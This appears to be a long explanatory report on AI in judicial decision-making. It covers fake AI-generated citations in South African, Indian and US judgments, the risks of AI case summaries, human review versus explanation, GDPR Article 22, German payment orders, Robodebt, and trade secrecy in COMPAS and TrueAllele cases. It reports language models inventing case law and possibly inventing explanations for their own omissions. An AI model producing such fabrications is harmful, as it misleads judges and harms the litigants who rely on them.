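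Explanations did help in an experiment on lending. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers used an AI system's predictions of who would default. When the explanation revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Judges don't earn such bonuses, but a judge with a large backlog might also prefer not to learn something that would oblige her to start again.

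The kind of explanation probably matters. A rationale gives the reader an argument for agreeing with the model. By contrast, the loan officers learned about a specific flaw in the system, and the Los Angeles assistant gave its users passages they could compare with the file. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, while explanations that helped people verify an answer could reduce it. Their own experiment can't confirm this, because every student with the assistant also had the quotations.

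### *FJL v TGO*

Accountability has also been tested in real courts. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced couple disputed school fees in the High Court of South Africa. The father wanted to move their two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge, refused. In March 2026 he also ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal.

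His written judgment for that later order relied several times on "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", a case that does not exist. It also gave wrong citations for real cases and attributed passages to cases that did not contain them. In some places the judgment recorded that the mother's barrister had supplied the references, but both sides agreed that she had not.

All three judges who heard the father's appeal upheld the order. Two thought it unnecessary to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she declined to find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to respond. If she had been able to conclude that a machine had really made the decision, she would have held that he had violated the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. The court in *FJL v TGO* therefore did not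 rule that a judge had delegated a decision to AI, and her remarks on delegation do not bind later courts.

The order survived only because Judge Opperman, in a higher court, then considered the matter afresh under genuine authorities and reached the same result. She also sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate. She noted that an acting judge who commits misconduct is usually not reappointed, which puts no finding on the public record. The constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. It was therefore uncertain whether the acting judge would even be blamed for the mistake, as an accountable judge is supposed to be.

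The father's lawyers found the errors by looking up the cases. He was wealthy and had senior counsel, but many parents in disputes over school fees have no lawyer. An invented case is also among the easiest AI errors to find, because anyone with access to a law library can check whether it exists. If the acting judge had relied on a summary that left out half of the father's evidence, the judgment might have looked sound.

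India's Supreme Court is stricter. In a July 2026 ruling that Judge Opperman quotes, it held that a decision relying on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result. Litigants in India therefore don't have to prove that the fake material made a difference, which they could hardly ever do. The rule also gives judges a strong reason to check the precedents they rely on. But in the South African case, it would have cancelled an order that three judges thought correct and left two children unsure, in the middle of the year, where they would go to school.

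A similar problem soon arose in South Africa's labour disputes system. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that a commissioner relied on a judgment that did not exist when he allowed unfair dismissal claims to proceed, apparently after using AI without checking its output. The Labour Court declared his ruling a nullity because the law protecting the insolvent employer barred the claims, so here the invented judgment had supported a wrong result.

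### The withdrawn American orders

Two US federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, PYMNTS reports. *Part Four* (MacKenzie, 2025) describes a New Jersey judge's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against a pharmaceutical company. A staff member had reportedly used an AI tool to produce a draft that cited cases that do not exist. The judge withdrew the opinion once he learned of the mistakes, issued a corrected one, and received no formal sanction.

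In one sense accountability worked, since the judge took responsibility and corrected the record. But he had already issued an opinion containing made-up law. When staff use AI, a judge may not know there is AI output to check. New South Wales partly addresses this problem by requiring staff to tell the judge when they use generative AI for research. A judge who knows that AI produced a draft can at least look up every case in it.

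### Omissions, and the comparison with clerks

A judge can look up a citation she sees on the page, but an omission from a summary gives her nothing to look up. If the summary omits a letter in which a landlord admits that the roof leaks, she may find every sentence accurate and still decide the tenant's case without knowing about the letter.

The order and wording of a summary can also influence the judge. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI products, says in an article that every ruling involves unseen choices of framing, and it thinks badly designed AI could make them harder to see. The article cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which the framing of a problem, or a number mentioned early on, influenced their decisions. If a summary opens with the tenant's arrears and mentions the leaking roof only on the last page, the judge may form a view of him before she knows why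 he stopped paying, and she would have no particular reason to suspect the summary.

Defenders of AI summaries reply that clerks pose the same risk. Judges in many countries rely on clerks to summarise files and draft judgments. A clerk can also overlook a letter, or play it down because she dislikes the tenant. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an award as assistant to an arbitrator in South Africa. The losing company discovered this from the arbitrator's bill and argued that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the argument. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, and the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

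That test would allow a good deal of help from AI, and the comparison defeats any objection that would also rule out clerks. But a judge can ask her clerk why the letter is missing and usually get a truthful answer, whereas a language model may invent an explanation for its omission. A clerk's tendency to overlook letters affects one judge's cases, while the same tendency in a widely used model affects hundreds of courts. The arbitrator's case also depended on consent. Litigants know that judges have clerks, but they often don't know that a judge has used AI.

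People may also correct a machine less thoroughly than they correct a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts reviewed student work alongside a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 per cent further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as AI-generated than if it was attributed to a person. Judges may differ from education experts, but the finding counts against assuming that a judge who edits her clerk's drafts well will edit a machine's equally well.

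AI is easier to supervise than a clerk in one respect, because a court can run a model on a thousand old files and count how often it misses a document that mattered. Nobody could ask a clerk to do that. Judges could use the results to learn which kinds of file they need to read in full. The comparison with clerks is therefore a fair defence of a tool if the court has tested it this way and litigants know about it.

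### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The safeguard with the clearest logic is for the judge to reach her own view before she sees the output. Psychologists tested this with volunteers who judged mock defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice misled volunteers more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it after. Similarly, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides a case in an area of law he knows well and then has AI draft the ruling, according to Minnesota Lawyer.

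| Safeguard | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | Wrong advice misled volunteers less | They were not judges |
| Time and a checklist | Unaided students spotted 8 of 11 serious defects, while the court had spotted none of 6 | Very few cases, and staff time is expensive |
| Quotations from the file | Worledge and colleagues' students were faster and more accurate | No group used the assistant without quotations |
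| Highlighting passages in the original | Nielsen and colleagues' 206 law students worked 30 per cent faster with no loss of quality | Tested on legal complaints, not whole case files |
| Training in the particular tool | Mehmood and colleagues' judges moved to tasks that are easier to check | Did not measure whether they caught more errors |
| A written rationale | Made advice more persuasive but decisions no more accurate | Tested on competition entries, not legal work |

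A judge can protect herself from the influence of a risk score or a draft by deciding before she sees it. This doesn't work for a summary, because she needs to know the evidence before she can decide. Highlighting is a better way to help her learn it. In the experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, one-sentence AI summaries did not make the students faster or better, while AI highlighting saved them nearly a third of their time. Highlighting can miss the landlord's letter, as a summary can, but the letter is still in the pages in front of the judge, and she may notice it.

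Quotations in an AI summary let a judge confirm what the tool found, but they don't show her what it missed. To test whether judges catch omissions, a court could occasionally give them a practice file with a summary that leaves out an important document, and record how many notice. If few did, the court would learn, without harming a litigant, that making judges accountable for AI summaries was not enough.

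## Can quick human review make up for a missing explanation?

People harmed by a tool's mistakes may notice the ones that judges miss. A tenant knows whether he paid his rent, and he has more reason to complain about an error than a busy judge has to look for one. The review exception relies on such complaints, so how much it protects people depends on how many of those wronged complain and what the human reviewer does in response.

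### Designing a review

Suppose software orders a tenant to pay his landlord $900 for damage to a flat. A reviewer can ignore the software and decide the claim afresh from the lease and the photographs, but this takes longer than checking the software's result. If she only checks the result and upholds it whenever she is unsure, the tenant will have to pay money he may not owe.

The court also has to decide whether he must pay in the meantime. If a request for review suspends the order, he loses little more than his time when the order is wrong. Otherwise he has to find $900 now and may struggle to get it back. But if requests suspend orders, a tenant who knows he owes the money can ask for a review just to put off paying.

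A review needs one deadline for the request and another for the answer. Someone without an explanation may need longer to work out what went wrong before requesting a review, unless they can object without giving grounds. A fee may also deter people who are in the right, since they may not want to risk $200 to dispute $900.

None of this helps people who don't know that they can ask. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites research on American state governments that used algorithms to make decisions. Some agencies failed to tell people about a decision, explained it badly, or gave too little information about how to appeal. Those people could have sued, but cost, time and ignorance of their rights can keep such cases out of court. The paper also describes a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West. Many of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's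 decision had difficulties, such as finding no instructions or never getting an answer.

The last choice is whether the reviewer sees the AI output. Findings conflict on how strongly the output sways people. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI Evidence and Due Process*, cites research in which the algorithm shaped the outcome in most cases, but in the Dane County trial it changed about one decision in 18. It is probably safest for the reviewer to decide first and look at the output afterwards. She then forms an independent view, and the court gets a record of where her decision differs from the output.

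MacKenzie, a retired American judge, thinks a real opportunity to contest an output matters more than whether anyone can explain it. But he thinks defendants need information to contest it, and he would give them independent test results, error rates for different groups, the conditions the tool was designed for, and the name of a human who reviewed the output and can answer questions about it. Most of this amounts to a general explanation, so even on his account, review does not entirely replace explanation.

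### The right to a human under Article 22

European Union law already includes a right that resembles the review exception. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.

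A court that automated its judgments would most likely need a law authorising it to do so. Article 22 of the GDPR does not list the safeguards such a law must contain. But the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in its SCHUFA ruling (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023) that they include at least the right to get a human to intervene, to put one's point of view and to challenge the decision.

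Article 22 has a rough counterpart to both exceptions. It does not normally apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, and if no human does, the person affected can demand that one step in. But it is vague about what that human then has to do. Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance points to an internal review by whoever made the decision, without specifying how to carry it out. So the article does not settle whether the tenant would get a fresh decision or a quick look at the old one.

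The GDPR also does not let organisations offer review instead of an explanation. People subject to these decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that in February 2025, in a case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, the court ruled that this means the procedure and principles actually applied. Criminal courts are largely outside the GDPR, but a separate directive covers them and has a similar rule on automated decisions.

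### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

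The case was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU ruled that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have that information.

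The same reasoning could apply to a court. A judge who refuses bail to nearly everyone with a score of 8 formally has the power to decide, as the bank did, but the score determines the result. If the ruling applies to courts, her signature alone would not make the decision a human one. This is a useful limit on the accountability exception because it depends on what the human does with the output, not on who is responsible for it.

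But it is harder to apply to judges than to banks. The Dane County trial showed that a judge can agree with a tool most of the time without relying on it much. A defendant would need to know what the judge would have decided without the score, and only a court that had run such a trial could tell him.

### Automated payment orders in Germany

German courts have long used a procedure in which software issues orders and a human steps in only if someone objects. A creditor can apply for a payment order instead of suing. According to the Europäisches Justizportal's *Europäischer Zahlungsbefehl*, part of the EU's online guide to national courts, every German state processes these applications by machine. The creditor names the claim and the amount but does not have to send evidence, and there is no upper limit on the amount. The court issues the order without checking whether the debtor owes the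 money.

The debtor then has two weeks to object. The order comes with a form for this, but any written objection will do. A late objection still counts if the court has not yet issued the second document, an enforcement order, which lets the creditor have the debt collected by force. Once the debtor has objected in time, the court cannot issue that order.

After an objection, the case goes before a judge only if one of the parties asks for a contested hearing. The creditor can ask in advance, in the original application. If neither party asks, the case stops and the debtor keeps his money. So the objection gives the debtor the protection of suspension at once, and the creditor has to decide whether the claim is worth arguing.

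The procedure shows when review can work without an explanation. The software does not assess whether the debt exists, so the debtor does not need to know how it works. He can compare the claim with his own records. If he has already paid the bill, he can see that the order is wrong, and a judge will hear the claim from the beginning. A defendant with a risk score cannot check it this way, because he has no record that shows how likely he is to miss court.

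Baden-Württemberg alone received about 337,000 applications for payment orders in 2023, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024). Companies filed 195,000 of these, lawyers and debt collectors filed 112,000, and private citizens filed only some 15,000 themselves. Most applicants therefore know the procedure well, while a debtor may be seeing it for the first time.

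These figures don't include an objection rate, but they can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Since 1982 the court in Stuttgart has dealt with about 30 million payment order cases and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, on average 42 days after the application. So about a third of cases ended without an enforcement order. Some of those debtors objected, but others will have paid, and some creditors will have given up, so the share of debtors who objected in time was probably well below a third.

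Nobody can tell from this how many of the other 20 million owed the money. People may stay silent because the claim is right, or because they are ill, read little German or ignore official letters. German legislators saw this danger early. A report to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, lists measures from a 1970s reform meant to encourage people to resist unjustified claims. They included stressing on the order that the court had not taken sides, ending creditors' influence over the design of the forms, enclosing an objection form and lengthening the deadline. These measures cost little, and a court using a newer kind of software could copy all of them.

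### Review before the decision

Courts can also do the human review before they issue a decision. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* mentions a German court that has begun using AI to prepare template text for judgments on air passengers' claims. If a judge reads the text before issuing it, every passenger gets a human review, including those who would never have asked for one.

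Reviewing every case reaches everyone, but the review may amount to very little in each case. A judge with a hundred similar airline cases has a finished text in front of her and no particular reason to think it is wrong. In a payment order case, the judge hears both sides because somebody has told her there is a dispute, so review on request gives real attention to the few people it reaches.

### Robodebt

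Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, let people challenge their debts in ways that looked adequate on paper. The government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not seem to match and the person did not supply payslips or other details, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

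Take a woman who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging her $26,000 income over the whole year gave $1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden earnings in every fortnight of her claim.

She could ask the department for a review and then go to a tribunal. But the letters did not make the averaging clear, and she had to disprove the debt herself, sometimes with payslips several years old. Many people paid. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about his rulings. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a Royal Commission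 found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt did not use AI, and anyone can follow the arithmetic once it is described, so it is a strong example of how an explanation can help a review. If the woman had been told "we divided your yearly income by 26", she would have known what was wrong and what evidence to send. Robodebt also shows the limit of correcting errors one at a time. The tribunal got Carney's cases right (function 1), but it did not publish its reasons, so its rulings guided nobody else (function 4) and journalists could not see the pattern (function 5).

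A German debtor, by contrast, could stop the process by returning a form, and the creditor then had to prove the claim. Humans did little at the first stage of either scheme. Much of the difference in protection came from who had to do the work after an objection.

### How many errors remain

A simple calculation shows how much a court can expect from review on request.

Errors left = cases × error rate × (1 − share of wronged people who seek review × share of those whom the reviewer puts right)

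Suppose a court automates 10,000 small claims and gets 4 per cent of them wrong, making 400 errors. If 25 per cent of the wronged people seek review, 100 of those cases go to a reviewer. If she corrects 80 per cent of them, 80 errors are fixed and 320 remain. The table changes one figure at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Errors at first | Corrected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80 | 320 |
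| Error rate falls to 2% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Half of the wronged people seek review | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| All of them seek review | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| Reviewers put every error right that they see | 400 | 100 | 300 |

With these figures, better reviewers make the least difference. Even perfect reviewers would leave 300 errors, because three-quarters of the wronged people never reach them. A court that wants its review to work should first spend money on a more accurate tool or on getting people to come forward, for example with a clear notice and an objection form.

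The same formula applies to review before the decision. There the reviewer sees all 400 errors, so the number she corrects depends on how many she notices. If she notices one in five, she corrects 80 and leaves 320, the same number as in the first row.

Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Suppose 5 per cent of the 9,600 people whose cases the software got right ask for a review. That gives the reviewer 480 more cases, nearly five times the number of genuine complaints. If she wrongly overturns a tenth of the 480, she adds 48 errors and the total rises from 320 to 368. A court should therefore measure how often its reviewers are right, rather than count every changed result as a success.

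### When the opaque system does better

People who favor judging tools by tested results could use this calculation to defend an opaque one. An opaque system leaves fewer errors than an explained one if its greater accuracy prevents more errors than an explanation would help reviewers catch.

Suppose the court could instead use an interpretable model that gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, making 500 errors, 100 more than the opaque tool. Its explanations help people recognise errors, so half of those wronged seek review, and reviewers who can see what went wrong correct 90 per cent of those cases. That corrects 225 errors and leaves 275, which is 45 fewer than remain with the opaque tool.

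If the opaque tool's error rate were 3 per cent, it would leave 240 errors, fewer than the interpretable model. The break-even point is about 3.4 per cent, so on these assumptions the opaque tool must make roughly 31 per cent fewer errors than the interpretable model to be the better choice. It would fall far short of that where the two are about equally accurate, as in the studies of reoffending. A language model that reads a tenant's whole file might well achieve that reduction over a points table.

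The total doesn't show who bears the errors. If well-off and confident people are more likely to seek review, the remaining errors will fall mostly on everyone else, and a court could reduce the total while making that imbalance worse. The formula also treats errors as unrelated. When a single fault causes many of them, as averaging did in Robodebt, one reviewer who traces it could lead the court to reopen all 400 cases. The reviewer is much more likely to trace the fault if somebody can explain the system.

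A court can't work out the values in the formula from complaints alone, because it doesn't hear from people who never complain. It could estimate them by having humans decide a random sample of cases afresh. In a sample of 500 cases, a reviewer would find about 20 errors and, at the same rate as before, correct 16. That is a lot of work for so few corrections, but it would let the court estimate how many errors it is missing.

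### Do explanations make people accept wrong decisions?

In the interpretable-model example, explanations made wronged people more likely to seek review, but new evidence suggests that explanations can have the opposite effect. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average answers on seven-point scales.

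| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached this recommendation) |

These shifts are substantial on a seven-point scale, but their size cannot be judged by the usual statistical measures without knowing the spread of the answers. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel the process is fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. This fits the psychological research behind relational theories of procedure.

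The result most relevant to review is that the two kinds of explanation had similar effects. Explaining how the AI works in general lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and explaining the litigant's own result lowered it by 0.93 points. A litigant cannot tell from the general explanation whether the AI made a mistake in her case, so most of the effect did not require information that would help a person check the ruling.

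This does not prove that explanations suppress justified appeals, because the participants were imagining a ruling and had no right answer to find. Fewer appeals would be good if the people who dropped them had weak cases, since they would save money and the court would save time, but bad if people with strong cases dropped them just as often. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a ruling with a mistake that the explanation reveals, such as another person's missed court date, and seeing whether they still intend to appeal. In the earlier lending experiment, people overrode a system more when an explanation exposed its bias, so a specific and faithful explanation might increase justified appeals.

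A small fall in appeals can cancel the benefit of better reviews. In the earlier example of the tool with 400 errors, suppose a reassuring explanation helps reviewers correct 90 per cent of the cases they see instead of 80, but cuts the share of wronged people who seek review from 25 to 20 per cent. Reviewers then correct 72 errors and leave 328, which is 8 more than with no explanation. Metikoš and Van Domselaar had this danger in mind when they wrote of "procedural sedatives".

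Other studies find that how a decision is presented affects how fair people think it is. *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, by Henning and Langenbach, reports an experiment on public decisions with 4,250 participants. Giving reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a human or a machine had made them, and reasons specific enough to the individual largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, examines the same gap between human and AI judges and ways to offset it.

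Familiarity may also matter. Park (2025), in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, ran an online experiment on court mediation with 1,000 people, in which an AI system acted as the mediator or proposed a settlement. Participants were sceptical at first, but notably less so once they had gone through the process and seen the proposal. Mediation is a favourable setting for AI because either side can reject the proposal, which is a stronger protection than any review.

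A court should not treat higher trust or fewer appeals as evidence that its tool is working, because both could change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If the court publishes appeal figures, it should show them alongside the error rate from a random sample of decisions. A low appeal rate is reassuring if the error rate is also low, but if the error rate is high, people are accepting decisions they ought to challenge.

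### When review comes too late

The errors discussed so far cost people money, which a court can order repaid, but no court can give a defendant back time spent in custody. Suppose that in all 400 errors a court wrongly detained someone because of a risk score, and that 100 of those people sought review and 80 succeeded. If each review took a week, those 80 cases would count as corrected in the table, even though the defendants would have spent a total of 560 days in custody.

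Suspension, which protects the German debtor so well, is hard to use for detention orders. If every request for review meant release, anyone detained could go free by asking, including the few who really are dangerous. If the order stands during the review, the review has to take hours, not days, to be worth much. The reviewer must also make a fresh decision without starting from the score. The defendant needs to know before the hearing what went into the score, since he may be the only person who can say that a missed court date counted against him was another man's.

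Similar problems arise wherever harm is quick and hard to undo. A family evicted on Monday gains little from winning a review on Friday if the landlord has already let the flat to someone else. A parent may win back custody only after the child has changed schools. The problem is milder with German payment orders. A debtor who misses the first deadline has two more weeks to contest the enforcement order, but the creditor can start collecting while the case goes on.

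Some errors will never prompt a request for review, however quick the review is. A man whom a tool wrongly rates as low risk will not complain about his release, and the person he goes on to threaten may not know the score existed. Prosecutors can challenge some of these decisions, but they would need a reason to suspect the tool. For decisions about liberty, a court therefore has to find the tool's mistakes before it relies on the output. A right to request human review afterwards can add to that check but cannot replace it.

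## Can commercial secrecy be justified in court?

A company that keeps the formula behind a risk score secret could explain the score to the defendant but has decided not to. A court can therefore ask the company to justify the secrecy, and order disclosure if the justification is poor. Most of the American rulings on this issue concern two products, the risk assessment tool COMPAS and the DNA program TrueAllele.

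### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included a COMPAS risk assessment, which was based on Loomis's criminal file and an interview. It scored his risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending from one to ten, and all three scores were high.

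The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and gave him six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the tool as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He argued that using the scores denied him due process because he could not check their accuracy, they described a group rather than him, and COMPAS took gender into account.

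The court rejected all three arguments. Earlier cases had held that a judge may not sentence someone on the basis of a report the defendant has had no chance to respond to. But the court said Loomis had the same report as the judge, so he could check the answers and point to other facts that made the scores look wrong. It accepted the use of group data alongside other factors, and said that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate.

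The first of these points wrongly treats checking the inputs as nearly as good as checking the formula. In 2016, a New York parole board denied parole to a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez after COMPAS rated him high risk. He discovered that one of the answers behind his score was wrong, but without the weights he could not show how much difference the error had made.

Secrecy hampered the court as well. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said COMPAS only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of gender without establishing who was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She also wrote that the court had made a mistake in refusing a brief from Northpointe.

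The ruling came with limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor can the scores be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently, and any report containing a COMPAS assessment must carry five cautions:

- The vendor has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or determines scores.
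- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The developers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

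The limits are hard to apply. Judges may use a score to divert a low-risk offender from prison but not to decide who goes to prison, and for a borderline offender these are the same decision. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limits, saying that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight, so it did not have to decide what a defendant is entitled to when a secret score changes his sentence.

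### How later courts have treated the ruling

The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis* in 2017. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, tells customers in its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the Wisconsin court unanimously allowed judges to keep using the tool, which is accurate but incomplete. Iowa's highest court also found no due process violation when a judge used a different risk tool at sentencing, according to Justia's *State v. Guise* (2018). But in *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a defendant must be able to see his complete risk assessment. That ruling is consistent with *Loomis* because the defendant there had the report and lacked only the formula.

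New York prisoners serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as juveniles later got more information about the formula. They argued that COMPAS counted their youth against them. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had a high score for violence, though it is unclear how his conviction at 13 affected it. New York's parole board has to consider the scores and explain any departure from them. In early 2021 a federal court ordered Northpointe to give the prisoners' lawyers the statistical models for two of its risk scales and the data behind them.

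The lawyers needed an expert to understand this material and chose Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for interpretable models. Northpointe objected that she wanted to put it out of business and that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York overruled the objection. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to keep the material confidential. Any harm from a leak would be financial, and a court could usually remedy it with an injunction or damages.

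The conditions were strict, however. Rudin would get the material only on paper, could not copy or "manipulate" it, and could not discuss it with the prisoners. She could do little statistical testing without typing the large dataset into a computer. The order also did not help the next prisoner with a high score, who would have to start again.

### Wexler's argument against a trade secret privilege

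A privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence. American courts developed a trade secret privilege mainly in civil disputes. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court applied it in a murder case and denied the defence TrueAllele's source code. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise the privilege at all.

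Her argument starts from the purpose of trade secret law, which is to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas. A defendant wants the information to test the evidence against him, not to compete with the company. Criminal procedure already requires him to show that what he asks for is relevant. If he can, the judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and how they use it. The privilege therefore makes a difference only when the evidence is relevant to the defence and the judge could have protected it with such an order.

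Wexler also thinks the privilege is harmful because it encourages vendors to claim secrecy too readily and suggests that the state values their property above a defendant's liberty. *AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Cofone, 2021) draws on her work to recommend that judges weigh the vendor's interest against the public's and order disclosure under seal where appropriate.

Patent cases support her argument. Courts in those cases often order a company to show its source code to the lawyers and experts of a direct rival, which has far more use for it than a murder defendant does. A vendor can fairly reply that protective orders sometimes fail and that leaks are hard to trace, but this is equally true in patent cases, where the person asking has less at stake.

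### The vendors' best case

Vendors argue, first, that without secrecy nobody would pay to develop these tools. Mark Perlin, who co-founded TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, says in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* that pirates can easily copy source code because it is only text. Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, adds that inventors of AI often cannot get useful patent protection, so secrecy is the natural alternative. If investment stopped, courts could lose DNA evidence that clears innocent people or convicts guilty ones.

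This is a good reason not to publish the code, but a weak reason to keep it from a defence expert who is bound by a court order. According to the same Forensic Magazine article, TrueAllele's competitor STRmix has never made a trade secret claim, so secrecy from defendants is evidently not essential to the business.

The next argument is that people would game a system they understood. Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, replies that people can game a system only if they can change what it measures, the change is easy, and it doesn't make them more deserving of a good result. A defendant can't change how often police have arrested him. If he turns up to court more reliably to improve his score, the score ought to improve.

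COMPAS also makes limited use of facts such as a person's criminal associates and drug use, and some of its information comes from an interview. A defendant could try to game the score by lying about his friends, but he can already guess which answer sounds better. If he knew the exact weights, he could work out which lies would help him most. A court could deal with that by showing the weights only to his lawyer and expert.

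The vendors' strongest argument is that testing protects defendants better than reading code does. Perlin, who makes this argument, estimated that a full review of TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code would take more than eight years. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* describes how the TrueAllele side ran five publicly available programs on DNA from a gun in a federal case. All five linked the gun to the defendant, Anderson, as TrueAllele had.

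The programs disagreed about how strongly the DNA evidence implicated the suspect. They calculate how many times more probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. The lowest figure was 1,710 and the highest was 17.2 trillion, about ten billion times as large. Two versions of the same program, likeLTD, gave 1,710 and 2.56 trillion. According to the article, the programs with the highest figures are the most powerful, and a newer version may well make better use of the data. But a juror might convict on a figure in the trillions and hesitate over one in the low thousands, and the defence has to know what the programs do differently to argue about which figure to believe.

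Validation studies of COMPAS have given mixed results. The Wisconsin court cited a New York study that found COMPAS satisfactorily accurate and a 2007 California review that found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A later California study found that it met the usual standard of accuracy for predicting reoffending in general, but not for predicting violence. Rodríguez needed to know how one wrong answer in his assessment had affected his score, but even a good validation study would have shown only how often COMPAS was right.

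### *Pickett* and the right to inspect code

The New Jersey Appellate Division rejected the vendor's arguments in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Two men had fired into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a 10-year-old girl. The Associated Press (2021) reported that DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, but that TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on one gun and the mask. New Jersey's courts had not examined the program before.

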